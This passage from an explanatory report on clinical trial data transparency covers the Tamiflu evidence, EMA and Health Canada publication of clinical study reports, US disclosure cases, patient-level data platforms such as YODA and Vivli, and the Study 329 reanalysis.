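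Their other reason was that the infected patients in the two groups might not be comparable. The trials confirmed influenza partly by looking for a fourfold rise in antibodies two or three weeks after the patient enrolled. Patients on oseltamivir were less likely to have such a rise (relative risk 0.92, 0.86 to 0.97) and less likely to count as infected (0.95, 0.91 to 0.99). If the drug suppresses antibodies, some patients on it who had influenza will have been counted as uninfected. Randomisation would then no longer guarantee that the infected patients on oseltamivir resembled those on placebo. Classifying patients only by a swab taken before the first dose would avoid the problem, because the drug could not have affected the result.

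A rough calculation with the Kaiser figures shows that the imbalance is too small to explain the whole difference in admissions. Of the 1,350 infected patients on oseltamivir, 9 went into hospital. If the count misses 5% of the infected patients in that group, about 71 people are missing. For the admission rate to match the 1.7% on placebo, about 15 of those 71, or one in five, would have had to go into hospital, which is very unlikely.

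Still, Dobson's result for hospital admissions is hard to reconcile with the result for all patients. If oseltamivir cut admissions among infected patients to 0.37 of the placebo rate, did nothing for the uninfected third, and both groups were equally likely to need a hospital, the relative risk across all patients should have been just under 0.6. The reviewers found 0.92, and 0.6 is at the very bottom of their confidence interval. Admissions were rare in these trials, so chance may have exaggerated the drug's benefit in Dobson's analysis or understated it in the reviewers' analysis.

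More trials have since strengthened the reviewers' case on this point. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 randomised trials with 6,166 patients. It counted only people with confirmed influenza, so uninfected patients could not have diluted the effect, and it found no reduction in first hospital admissions. The result was similar in high-risk patients, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a useful benefit.

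The claim that treatment halves hospital admissions, on which the American pandemic plan relied, therefore no longer has adequate support from trials. A smaller benefit remains possible, especially in people at higher risk of serious illness.

### Deaths in hospital patients

In Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, Wendy Barclay, an influenza virologist at Imperial College London, pointed out that most of the trials had enrolled previously healthy adults with seasonal influenza. In a pandemic, many patients might be much sicker. The trials also provided almost no evidence about deaths, since only one person died in all the oseltamivir treatment trials the reviewers analysed, and that patient was on placebo and did not have influenza.

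Researchers therefore turned to observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive the drug with patients who did not. The PRIDE Research Consortium's *Post-pandemic Review of anti-Influenza Drug Effectiveness (PRIDE Study)*, the largest of these, pooled records of more than 29,000 people hospitalised with influenza during the 2009–10 pandemic. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 19% lower in patients who had received antivirals like oseltamivir (odds ratio 0.81, 0.70 to 0.93). Roche funded this study too, through an educational grant to the University of Nottingham. The consortium said the company had no access to the data and no preview of the results.

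Studies of this kind can easily make a drug look better than it is. Suppose two patients enter hospital on Monday and their doctors intend to start oseltamivir on Wednesday. One dies on Tuesday and counts as an untreated death. The other lives until Wednesday, takes the drug and counts as treated. The treated group looks healthier even if the drug does nothing, because patients had to survive long enough to join it. Doctors can also bias the results in the other direction if they give the drug first to the patients who seem most likely to die.

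Heneghan and colleagues tested how much the timing of treatment matters. They found 30 observational studies of the 2009 pandemic strain and requested patient-level data from all of them, but obtained it for only four, with 3,071 patients and 242 deaths. A standard analysis of the patients with recorded survival times gave a hazard ratio of 0.75, meaning the death rate at any given time was a quarter lower on oseltamivir. The team then counted patients as treated only from the day they started the drug, and accounted for the many who left hospital alive. When they also adjusted for other differences between patients, the hazard ratio was 1.03 (0.64 to 1.65).

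So the apparent benefit in those four studies depended heavily on the method of analysis. The result doesn't justify the team's statement elsewhere that oseltamivir "has no protective effect on mortality", because the interval ranges from about a third fewer deaths to two-thirds more. The four studies may also differ from the 26 whose data the team never received.

It is still an open question whether oseltamivir helps patients hospitalised with influenza, who might benefit most. Bai, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, followed 11,073 adults in hospital with influenza. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 1.8 percentage points lower in those who received oseltamivir within two days of admission. They took this as support for current guidelines, which recommend the drug for these patients.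 They also called for randomised trials, since theirs was another observational study in which doctors had decided who received the drug.

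## How regulators came to publish clinical study reports

EMA began releasing clinical study reports on request in late 2010, and in October 2016 it also began publishing reports on new medicines online without waiting for requests. Drug companies fought release on request in court for about seven years, and EMA suspended most of the online publication for nearly five. Canada now publishes much the same documents as EMA, while the United States still releases them case by case.

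### The diet-drug complaint

In June 2007, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked EMA for the reports and protocols of 15 placebo-controlled trials of two diet drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They wanted to see whether the results held up after accounting for the trials' many missing weight measurements, and to compare the protocols with the published articles. EMA refused because it thought disclosure would harm the manufacturers' commercial interests, and in October the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman.

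Over the next three years, EMA argued that competitors could use the reports to develop a similar drug or work out a company's long-term plans. It said an international trade agreement required it to protect test data. It also said that removing personal details would take too much staff time, since the file on one drug filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages. The remaining text, it said, would be worthless to the researchers. In October 2008, while the complaint was still open, EMA recommended taking rimonabant off the market because of its psychiatric side effects, but it continued to withhold the trial reports.

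The European Ombudsman's staff inspected the files in October 2009 and found nothing about the drugs' composition or manufacture. The reports identified patients only by number, and investigators' names were separate from the rest of the text, so EMA could easily remove them. In his 2010 decision, the Ombudsman concluded that the reports contained no commercially confidential information and that refusing access was maladministration. He therefore did not need to decide whether the public interest would have outweighed commercial harm.

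EMA's complaint about the workload had more substance. The orlistat trials ran to between 1,500 and 2,000 pages each, and the rimonabant trials to an estimated 4,000 to 26,000. The researchers pointed out that the Danish Medicines Agency had released 56 reports on a third diet drug, but those came to only 14,309 pages in total.

The Ombudsman cannot force an EU body to comply, but EMA agreed in August 2010 to release the reports, less than three months after he publicised his finding. The reports arrived the following February. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (2011), in *Opening up data at the European Medicines Agency*, calculated that they had spent 1,028 days waiting for replies and caused 130 days of delay themselves.

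### Access on request and the companies' lawsuits

EMA told the Ombudsman that it would apply the same principles to future requests. It wrote them into Policy 0043, which took effect in December 2010 and sets out how EMA applies the EU's freedom of information law to documents about medicines. Anyone can ask for any document EMA holds. EMA consults the company, decides what to redact and sends the document to the requester. The Tamiflu reviewers were among the first to benefit. EMA doesn't automatically publish the documents it releases this way, and requesters have to know enough about a drug's file to ask for the right ones.

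AbbVie and InterMune brought the first lawsuits in early 2013, after EMA agreed to release trial reports on AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira and InterMune's lung drug Esbriet, each to a competing drug company. That April, the EU's General Court told EMA to hold the reports back while the cases continued. The Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, overturned those orders in November. AbbVie dropped its suit in April 2014 after EMA accepted a redacted version, and InterMune's case also ended without a judgment, so neither case settled whether trial reports were confidential.

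Emily O'Reilly, who had become Ombudsman in 2013, wanted to know what EMA had agreed to hide in the Humira reports. She opened an inquiry the same month and later sent EMA 76 questions. BioWorld's *EMA in major climbdown on data transparency* reports that EMA conceded in its reply that it had no justification for a large share of the redactions. Readers of the reports could not have found this out without her inquiry.

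The courts finally ruled in two later cases. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a clinical study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Both companies argued that EMA had to apply a "general presumption of confidentiality" to their reports. This doctrine allows an EU body to treat a whole category of documents as confidential without examining each one.

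The Court of Justice rejected the argument in January 2020, more than four years after EMA had decided to release the documents. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of both judgments, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an EU body may presume that documents are confidential but doesn't have to, and EMA was entitled to examine the reports passage by passage. Before EMA decides, a company that wants to keep a passage secret has to identify it and explain how disclosure would cause specific, foreseeable harm. PTC had claimed only a general risk that competitors would misuse the report, and its witness statements came too late to be considered.

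PTC also argued that early release would interfere with decisions on generic copies of its drug. The Court answered that those decisions would be made in separate procedures, and that EMA had already finished assessing PTC's own application.

The rulings protect EMA's choice to disclose but do not oblige it to continue, because the Court left agencies free to rely on general presumptions of confidentiality. The outcome was not certain in advance. cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* notes that Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court on the case, had sided with PTC.

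Companies still sue EMA over disclosure, but several recent suits concern documents other than clinical study reports. *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) lists suits by Teva over scientific advice, by Mylan over a periodic safety report, and by Biohaven over EMA's assessment of an application that Biohaven had withdrawn.

The companies were right that competitors would use the system. Another drug company had asked for the PTC report, as with Humira and Esbriet. Of the 732 requests EMA received in 2025 for documents of all kinds, the drug industry made 336, consultants 86, and universities and research institutes 137. Companies are now the main users of a policy that began with two academics, though these figures don't show that the industry's requests harmed anyone.

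EMA rarely refuses access outright. Of the 475 requests it closed in 2025, it granted full or partial access in 309 cases and refused 14, mostly to protect commercial interests. In 52 cases it did not have the document. Delay is a bigger obstacle. Another 421 requests were waiting in a queue for EMA to start on them, which would take more than ten months to clear at the 2025 rate. EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) states that the agency answered 86% of requests on time, but this excludes time in the queue because EMA starts counting only when it tells the requester that work has begun.

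### What EMA publishes under Policy 0070

On 2 October 2014, EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes trial reports on its own initiative. The policy covers applications submitted to EMA for EU-wide approval of a medicine from January 2015 onward, including those refused or withdrawn. Including these is valuable because a company has little reason to publish trials of a drug it failed to get approved.

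EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the documents the agency publishes. The clinical overview is the company's critical analysis of its evidence, and the clinical summary is a longer factual account. The list also includes the clinical study reports and three of their appendices: the protocol, the blank case report form and the description of the statistical methods. In 2025 the study reports and their appendices made up about 98% of the pages EMA published.

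The published reports omit the other appendices, including most of the listings of individual patients and the completed case report forms, so readers usually cannot check how the sponsor coded an ordinary event. In the invented painkiller trial, readers could find all four cases of self-harm in the full tables, but not the investigator's note that the woman took the pills "on purpose".

Narratives of serious events are in the main body of the report, so EMA publishes them. Companies have sometimes wanted to redact them completely to protect privacy. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025) rejects this as a general practice. Companies should remove details that could identify the patient and leave the adverse event readable. They may redact a whole narrative only in exceptional cases, and must explain why. They may leave out individual listings of abnormal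 laboratory values, but must anonymise and include any other patient listings in the main body.

Policy 0070 also excludes older applications, medicines that companies submitted to national regulators, and trials by independent researchers that nobody submitted to EMA. It would not have made the Tamiflu reports public, because Roche applied for European approval long before 2015.

### How a company proposes redactions

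The process starts while EMA is still assessing the medicine. The dates below apply to a standard application for a new medicine. The "opinion" is the recommendation EMA's committee on human medicines makes before the European Commission's formal decision.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 121 of the assessment | EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to comment |
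| Day 181 to 30 days after the opinion | The company submits the reports with its proposed redactions marked |
| The next 84 days at most | EMA reviews the redactions and the company responds |
| Within 120 days of the opinion | The company submits final versions and EMA publishes them |

Companies that withdraw an application have 60 days to submit their redactions, and EMA aims to publish within 150 days of the withdrawal.

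A company can propose redactions for two reasons, and EMA has less control over those that protect personal data. The company chooses the anonymisation method after estimating how easily someone could recognise a participant, and describes the method in a report. EMA checks that the company followed EMA's guidance consistently and can ask for changes, but does not formally approve the method. It publishes the company's report next to the trial documents, so readers can see in general terms what the company removed and why. Light blue boxes marked "PPD", for protected personal data, cover the redacted passages.

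A company that wants to redact information as commercially confidential must justify each proposed redaction in a table. EMA's default position is that clinical data are generally not confidential. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, information qualifies only if it is innovative and not already public, its release would harm the company's economic or competitive position, and there is no public interest in releasing it. Details of a laboratory test that the company developed might qualify, but information that readers need to judge the drug's safety or the reliability of the results does not.

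If EMA rejects a redaction, the company can restore the text or go to court. If the company asks the court for an emergency order, EMA publishes the report with the company's redactions and replaces that version once the court has ruled on the request.

Redactions of commercially confidential information that EMA accepts appear as black boxes with a red "CCI" label. EMA publishes neither the company's justifications nor its own conclusions about them, so readers can't easily judge how strictly it applies its test. The Humira episode gives them some reason to check. Publishing the justifications in general terms, as EMA does for personal data, would help.

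### Terms of use and the missing patient-level data

EMA's draft terms of use in May 2014 would have let people read the reports only on a screen. Researchers and the Ombudsman protested, because nobody can realistically analyse thousands of pages without saving, searching and copying from them. EMA dropped this restriction before it adopted the policy. Readers now log in with an EMA account and choose between viewing on screen and full access. Applied Clinical Trials reported that users could download, print and save the reports but could not use them commercially. Users must also agree not to try to identify patients.

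Allen & Overy's *EMA issues revised guidance on the publication of clinical data* describes two planned phases of Policy 0070, with clinical reports published first and individual patient data second. EMA set no date for the second phase and has never started it. At a webinar for the 2023 restart, EMA gave companies the impression that it was unlikely to start the second phase soon.

Privacy is harder to protect in a dataset than in a report, and EMA mostly had no datasets to publish. Its 2022 pilot for collecting datasets is meant to help its own assessors. If EMA made such submissions routine, it would at least hold the data that the second phase requires. For now, outsiders who want a dataset generally have to apply to the sponsor.

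### First releases, suspension and restart

EMA opened its clinical data website on 20 October 2016 with clinical reports on two medicines, the cancer drug Kyprolis and the gout drug Zurampic. Citeline's *It's Started* put the number of reports at over 100, and they ran to about 260,000 pages. In the first year, EMA published the files from 54 applications for 50 medicines.

Britain's departure from the EU then forced EMA to move from London to Amsterdam, and EMA suspended publication at the end of 2018 to save staff time. The pandemic prolonged the suspension, but EMA published clinical data on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments throughout, which shows that it could still run the process when it made publication a priority.

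EMA resumed publication for other medicines in stages. It began with new active substances (drugs not previously authorised in the EU) that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards, and published the first of these packages in January 2024. In May 2025 it extended the policy to all other new applications, including new uses and new forms of existing medicines, except generics, biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs) and "hybrid" applications, which rely partly on another product's data. *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager, 2024) explained that the excluded applications usually contain few clinical data and that few people had looked at those data when EMA did publish them.

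EMA published files from 41 applications in 2023, 73 in 2024 and 92 in 2025. The 2025 files contained 5,370 documents and 2,439,274 pages, or about 26,500 pages per application. The page total was almost twelve times what EMA released on request that year. The 2025 output still fell well short of EMA's forecast of 120 applications and 8,000 documents. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that use of the website rose in 2024 and then levelled off.

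The suspension left a gap of almost five years. In 2023, the European Ombudsman asked EMA how it would deal with the data that had piled up, and EMA said it was still working out a strategy. Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, presented two options on EMA's behalf. EMA could publish the old files in order of date or priority, which would take a lot of staff time, or publish a file only when somebody asked for it. EMA preferred the second option.

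This is a reasonable way to spend limited staff time, and one person's request makes the file available to everybody. But the requests go through the same system that had 421 unstarted requests at the end of 2025. Doctors have for years been prescribing the medicines approved during the suspension, and reviewers who want to check the trials behind them have to know that they can request the files, and then wait in that queue.

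### Health Canada

Canada reached a similar system by a different route. Vanessa's Law, passed in 2014, allowed the health minister to give confidential business information to people working to protect public health. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, used the law to ask Health Canada, the national regulator, for trial reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and three human papillomavirus vaccines. Health Canada would release the reports only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. Doshi refused, as the Tamiflu team had with Roche, and took the regulator to court.

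The Federal Court ruled in his favour in July 2018 and ordered Health Canada to hand over the reports. It found the demand for confidentiality unreasonable because the purpose of the law was to let researchers tell the public about a drug's harms. The ruling rejected secrecy as a condition of access on request, but it did not create Canada's publication scheme, which Health Canada had already proposed in December 2017.

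Health Canada's scheme began in March 2019. Once the regulator has made its final decision on a drug, the clinical information in the application legally stops being confidential business information, except for information that the company did not use to support its application and test methods that only the company uses. Companies have fewer grounds for withholding information than under EMA's test, because they cannot protect a passage simply by showing that its release would hurt them competitively.

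Health Canada publishes reports on new drugs without waiting for a request and accepts requests for older ones, with no equivalent of EMA's 2015 cut-off. It also covers higher-risk medical devices, which EMA does not approve. Like EMA, it leaves out the appendices with individual patient listings and completed case report forms.

The two agencies have started to share the work. They use the same form for anonymisation reports, and in a pilot, one agency reviews the redactions and both publish the result. This could reduce the delays at EMA, but only when a company applies to both agencies at about the same time with largely the same documents.

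### The United States

In January 2018 the FDA announced a pilot in which it would publish parts of the main trial reports for up to nine newly approved drugs, if their makers agreed. Only Janssen volunteered, with a report on its prostate cancer drug Erleada. The FDA ended the pilot in 2020 and chose to focus on making its own reviews easier to read. The poor response is not surprising, because the pilot gave companies nothing in return for taking part.

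The FDA still publishes its reviews when it approves a new drug. They can be more probing than anything a company writes, and they sometimes include the FDA's own analyses of the patient-level data. But they are not the trial reports, and readers can't use them to check every outcome against the protocol. In 2025 the FDA also began publishing the letters it sends when it turns down applications, which explain its objections but don't include the underlying reports.

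Anyone who wants the reports themselves has to file a freedom of information request, and American courts have been more receptive than European ones to claims of commercial harm. The journalist Charles Seife sued the FDA for passages it had redacted from study reports on eteplirsen, which, like PTC's drug, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2022, accepting that disclosure would foreseeably harm the manufacturer, Sarepta. The outcome differed from the PTC case partly because Sarepta had explained in detail how competitors could use the information, and PTC had not.

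The largest American release came from a lawsuit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested the full approval file in August 2021, days after the FDA licensed the vaccine. The FDA then estimated the file at more than 329,000 pages and offered to process at least 500 a month, so the release could have taken about 55 years. It said that staff had to check each page for personal and confidential information, and that the office responsible had only ten people and hundreds of other requests.

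In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas, Mark Pittman, ordered the FDA to produce 55,000 pages a month instead. He later adjusted the schedule, but the FDA released most of the file within about a year. In December 2024 he also ordered it to release the separate file on the vaccine's emergency authorisation.

These documents went beyond what EMA or Health Canada publishes. They included completed case report forms and electronic datasets, both de-identified, and parts of the manufacturing file. EMA published clinical reports on the same vaccine without a lawsuit, but did not include the forms or datasets. The group had to sue to get the court order, which applied only to this vaccine and did not change how the FDA handles trial reports on other drugs.

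## How researchers request patient-level data through YODA and Vivli

EMA and Health Canada publish trial reports but not datasets, so researchers who want to rerun a trial's statistical analysis usually have to apply to its sponsor. Many large companies take these applications through an online platform, where approved applicants sign an agreement and normally analyse the data inside a secure remote system. Three of the largest platforms are the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR). Their application requirements are similar, but they differ in who can reject a request.

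### Why companies use an intermediary

A company that decides who may see its data has a conflict of interest. If it turns away a critic, as Roche did over Tamiflu, people suspect it is hiding something, and if it approves researchers it likes, sceptics discount whatever they find. Companies also have a fair reason to want proposals screened, because a careless analysis can make a safe drug look dangerous. An outside body with no product to defend can do this screening.

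Yale professors Joseph Ross and Harlan Krumholz founded YODA, which began with reviews of Medtronic's data on a bone-growth protein. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014. In Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017), Ross said the company "transfers full authority to us". Its chief medical officer, Joanne Waldstreicher, said it was the first company to give an outside organisation full rights to decide on access. YODA's only other current partner is Kenvue, formerly Johnson & Johnson's consumer health business.

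CSDR and Vivli each serve many companies. CSDR has taken requests since May 2013, and Vivli opened in July 2018. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes Vivli as a neutral party that supports a range of access rules, from full download to use only inside a secure system.

### One request, from proposal to publication

Suppose a university team wants to recount the cases of self-harm in the invented painkiller trial, and the sponsor shares its data through YODA. YSPH-DSDE's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026), a guide from the Yale School of Public Health, describes the process the team would follow.

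The team first checks whether YODA lists the trial. If it doesn't, the team can ask for it. The company then decides whether it can lawfully and ethically share the data and whether preparing them is practical, which is its main chance to refuse.

The team then submits a research proposal and declares its conflicts of interest. The lead researcher must belong to an institution that can oversee research, such as a university or government agency, so a private individual can't apply. YODA rejects projects meant for lawsuits or commercial purposes. It explicitly accepts projects that check earlier research.

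YODA's staff ask whether the proposal has a clear scientific purpose, whether the data can answer the question, and whether summary results would be enough. The company reports whether it or its partners are already doing similar work, but overlap does not rule out approval. If the staff can't judge the scientific merit, they consult outside experts and an independent steering committee. YODA posts the proposal, a summary of the company's assessment, any outside reviews and its own decision online.

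Next, the university signs a data use agreement, whose terms depend on the company. The agreement lasts a year, and the team can apply to renew it. Approved proposals can still fail while the agreement is being negotiated. On CSDR, 64 of 484 did, because the applicants withdrew, stopped replying or would not accept the terms.

Before sharing the data, the company removes or alters details that could identify patients. The self-harm team could therefore lose evidence it needs, such as an investigator's note about an overdose, because that kind of note might identify a patient.

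The team works on a remote system that has standard statistical software but does not let users copy or download the data. If they need another tool, YODA has to ask the company whether adding it is feasible. *Opening clinical trial data*, an account by researchers who had submitted four proposals to CSDR, complained that such a system limits the analysis to what the platform allows. The team that reanalysed Study 329 used a similar remote system run by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

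Finally, YODA requires the team to report its findings, and journal editors decide whether to publish them. The team must destroy any local copies of the data, but can still look at the data for five years to answer questions about its paper. It needs a new approval for any new analysis.

The other platforms follow similar steps but divide the decisions differently.

| Decision | YODA | Vivli | CSDR |
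|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to offer a trial | Company | Company or other contributor | Company or other sponsor |
| Whether the proposal has merit | YODA | Contributor, or an independent panel if the contributor opts for one | Independent panel, after a check by the sponsor |
| Whether competition with the company's own work can justify refusal | No | Yes | Yes |

Contributors to Vivli also set their own conditions. Roche uses the independent panel, but *Autogene cevumeran with or without atezolizumab in advanced solid tumors*, a report of one of its trials, states that readers must wait at least 18 months after the last patient's visit to request the data.

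### How many requests succeed

| | YODA | Vivli | CSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | Over 500 (January 2026) | 8,711 (October 2026) | 3,072 (April 2024) |
| Requests received | – | 2,233 | 757 |
| Approved | 431 (January 2025) | 1,054 | 484 |
| Refused | – | 281 | 117 |
| Abandoned by the applicant | – | 865 | 222 |
| Publications | 215 (January 2026) | 646 | 129 |

The Vivli figures come from Vivli (2026), and the CSDR figures come from its *Metrics* page (2024), the latest it has posted. Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) gives the number of requests YODA approved but not the number it refused.

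On both Vivli and CSDR, applicants abandoned far more requests than the platforms or companies refused. Some applicants will have lost interest or funding, and others may have given up because of delays or because they expected a refusal. The counts don't separate these cases, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that access is easy.

CSDR's refusal figures also omit most of the trials that sponsors declined to share. Before submitting a proposal, researchers can ask about trials the site does not list. By September 2022, they had asked about roughly 1,790 such trials, and sponsors had refused 1,034. GSK agreed to share 216 of 303, while Astellas agreed to share 10 of 99.

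CSDR has shrunk since Applied Clinical Trials published *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (2017), while Vivli has grown quickly. Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reports that by November 2022 Vivli had received about 621 requests, approved 342 and denied 62. Over the next four years, Vivli received roughly 1,600 more requests and approved roughly 700 more.

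Several published figures conflict with these totals. Vivli's categories add up to 299 more than its total requests, probably because a request involving several companies can have more than one status. Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) states that more than 800 proposals had been approved "this year". That must be a running total, because 800 approvals in 2025 on top of the 342 by late 2022 would exceed the 1,054 that Vivli reported in October 2026. At a 2026 meeting of PHUSE, an industry group for clinical data specialists, a speaker said that platforms such as Vivli and YODA had handled nearly 600 requests, but Vivli alone has received almost four times as many.

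The figures for papers based on Johnson & Johnson's trials differ more widely. Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, found 1,699 further papers that used patient-level data from 294 trials on YODA, but the trials' own investigators wrote 69% of them. The search also included outsiders' papers regardless of how they had obtained the data, so the remaining 530 did not necessarily use data obtained through YODA. The Yale guide's count of 215 is the better measure of the papers that resulted from YODA's data sharing.

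### Which questions companies turn away

Vivli publishes refusals with the company's name, the stated reason and the proposal's title. One request can appear several times if several companies refused it. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* (2026) has about 275 entries for April 2026, not counting refusals for lack of scientific merit.

Many of the reasons are mundane. In 26 entries the trial had never collected the data the applicant wanted, and in 40 the request fell outside the company's sharing policy. Some proposals also look poorly developed. The title of one is just a trial's registration number, and the title of another is "We want to find any biomarkers could suggest for the efficacy."

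In 42 entries, however, the company was protecting its own plans or commercial position. Twenty-five of these requests competed with papers the company planned to publish. Bayer gave this reason for refusing a study of how its kidney drug finerenone affects blood potassium, a safety question because high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. AbbVie cited a conflict of interest or competitive risk when it refused a study of delayed responses to adalimumab, which it sells as Humira. Sanofi, which makes enzyme treatments for Pompe disease, refused an evaluation of whether such treatments are effective and worth their cost, saying the study would not be in patients' best interests.

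Companies cited a risk of identifying patients in only 10 entries. Privacy concerns may have kept other trials off the platform, but they rarely explain refusals to share data from trials listed there.

Companies sometimes gave incompatible reasons for refusing the same proposal. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* (2025) includes a project that aimed to identify groups of patients who did unusually well in trials. GSK refused access to 71 trials on the grounds that the project's aim was commercial or related to litigation, while Boehringer Ingelheim refused access to 28 on the grounds that it lacked clear scientific merit. Bayer thought its data unsuitable for the project, AstraZeneca cited legal or consent restrictions, and Duke University had not collected the necessary data. The first two reasons are judgements about the proposal itself, which a single independent reviewer would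 have made once for all the organisations, while the last three depend on the data each organisation holds.

The 2025 list also includes 13 projects that at least one contributor refused for lack of scientific merit. Three of them set out to reanalyse trials or check their integrity. Pfizer and Regeneron both refused one of these, a reanalysis of trials behind European drug approvals. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues later published the results in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022). A journal had peer-reviewed and accepted their protocol before they began, so the claim that the project lacked merit is hard to believe.

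The list gives only titles, so the other two may have been weaker. Companies refused requests, and so did the Medical Research Council, a British public funder, which turned down the project on trial integrity.

### What researchers use the data for

Few applicants try to check an original result. The three platforms and a smaller one for Bristol Myers Squibb's trials had together approved 586 requests by the time Vivli had approved its first 84. Only four of the 586 were to reanalyse or corroborate a published finding. More than three-quarters were to study new questions about old trials or to develop statistical methods.

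The published papers show the same pattern. Siebert and colleagues identified 88 publications that used data from YODA, Vivli and CSDR, and three were reanalyses. Both counts are several years old and the platforms have since grown, but there is little sign of a change. Vivli's *2026 publications* (2026) includes a paper on whether a history of bleeding predicts heart problems in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Another paper is described as a reanalysis of a brain cancer trial, but it compares the trial's patients with patients from outside it, so it isn't simply a check of the original analysis.

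These uses are valuable, and some can change how doctors treat patients. But the number of publications is a poor measure of how often outsiders test a sponsor's conclusions. Refusals can't be the main reason for the shortage of reanalyses, because few people apply to do them. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* points to academic incentives that reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. A reanalysis that confirms the original result takes a lot of work and may interest few journals.

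### How long access takes

YODA aims to decide on a request within 30 days, and to provide the data within another 30 days of receiving the signed agreement. Neither target includes the time lawyers spend on the agreement. For 47 proposals submitted to CSDR in 2021, the sponsors' checks took two months on average, the panel's review one month and the agreement 1.4 months. CSDR reported the time from submission to access for only four proposals, with a median of five months.

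Siebert and colleagues had much more difficulty getting data. They asked sponsors for data from 62 trials, chosen at random from the main trials behind new medicines that the EU approved on EMA's advice between 2017 and 2019. They obtained data for only 10. The median wait for those was 253 days, and a quarter took longer than 469 days.

Those waits are a poor measure of how fast the platforms work, because they partly reflect legal review at the team's own institution and only some of the sponsors directed the team to a platform. They better indicate what a researcher can expect when they need a particular recent trial and can't substitute another.

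According to *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*, another Roche trial report, researchers can use Vivli's secure workspace free for 365 days and then pay a daily charge. A team that finds something unexpected late in its work may have to pay to investigate it.

### The US rule on bulk data

Since 8 April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has prohibited or restricted transfers of large quantities of Americans' sensitive personal data to six countries and to people and organisations under their jurisdiction. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to *FAQ DOJ Bulk Transfers Final Rule EO 14117* (2025) from ACRO, a trade body for companies that run clinical research.

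The DOJ's bulk data rule applies even to de-identified data, according to HLTH's *DOJ Bulk Data Rule* (2025). Splitting a dataset into smaller releases may not avoid the rule either. Cooley's *The DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule’s Imminent Relevance to Life Sciences* notes that the threshold for "bulk" counts transactions over the previous 12 months. However, the final version widened the exemptions for research, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ restricts data transfers to protect national security*.

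Vivli told its members in 2025 that it was helping them comply with the rule. Its list of refusals never mentions the rule, but the number of entries citing "legal, contractual or consent provisions" that prevented sharing rose from seven in February 2025 to 74 by April 2026. Over the same period, refusals of requests that fell outside a company's policy rose only from 27 to 40.

The timing suggests that the rule caused some of the increase, but the list isn't detailed enough to confirm this. It doesn't give the applicants' countries or the specific legal obstacle, and the category also covers patients' consent and contracts with other companies. Roche accounts for 39 of the 74 entries and had none in the earlier list, so a change in how Roche handles or labels refusals could explain much of the rise. Vivli could resolve the question by listing refusals under the US rule separately.

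### How independent each platform is

YODA gives outsiders the most protection from a company that dislikes their question. Once a trial is on the platform, Yale decides who may use it, and anyone can read the reasons. But Yale has no authority over trials that Johnson & Johnson decides it cannot share, and the company also funds the project. YODA's leaders disclose in Taherifard and colleagues' study that they receive support from Johnson & Johnson. Waldstreicher told Applied Clinical Trials, in *J&J Propels Data Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, that Krumholz had been her medical school classmate.

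There is no evidence that YODA has refused a critic's data request to please Johnson & Johnson, but most evidence about how well YODA works comes from people with a stake in it. Four Johnson & Johnson employees, all shareholders, co-authored Taherifard and colleagues' study, although the paper states that the funder had no role in its design or conduct.

On CSDR, the sponsors' control over which trials to offer matters more than their power to reject proposals. They turned down only 26 proposals at the first check, while the independent panel rejected or requested resubmission of 91. Independent reviewers are evidently willing to refuse proposals, but their refusals are easier to trust because they have no drug to protect.

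Vivli's decisions are the least independent of the three, because a contributor that does not use Vivli's panel can judge requests to examine its own drug. But with 59 contributors, Vivli relies less on any single company than YODA does, and its public list shows which companies refuse requests and why. A company that wanted its refusals to be more credible could leave those decisions to Vivli's panel, as Roche has done.

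## The reanalysis of paroxetine Study 329

Few researchers who obtain trial data use them to check a published result. The best-known team to do so reanalysed Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The trial's sponsor, SmithKline Beecham, became part of GSK in 2000 and sold the drug as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. The 2001 journal article on the trial presented paroxetine as effective and well tolerated. In 2015 the team, following the trial's original plan, found no evidence that the drug worked and more suicidal behaviour among the patients who took it.

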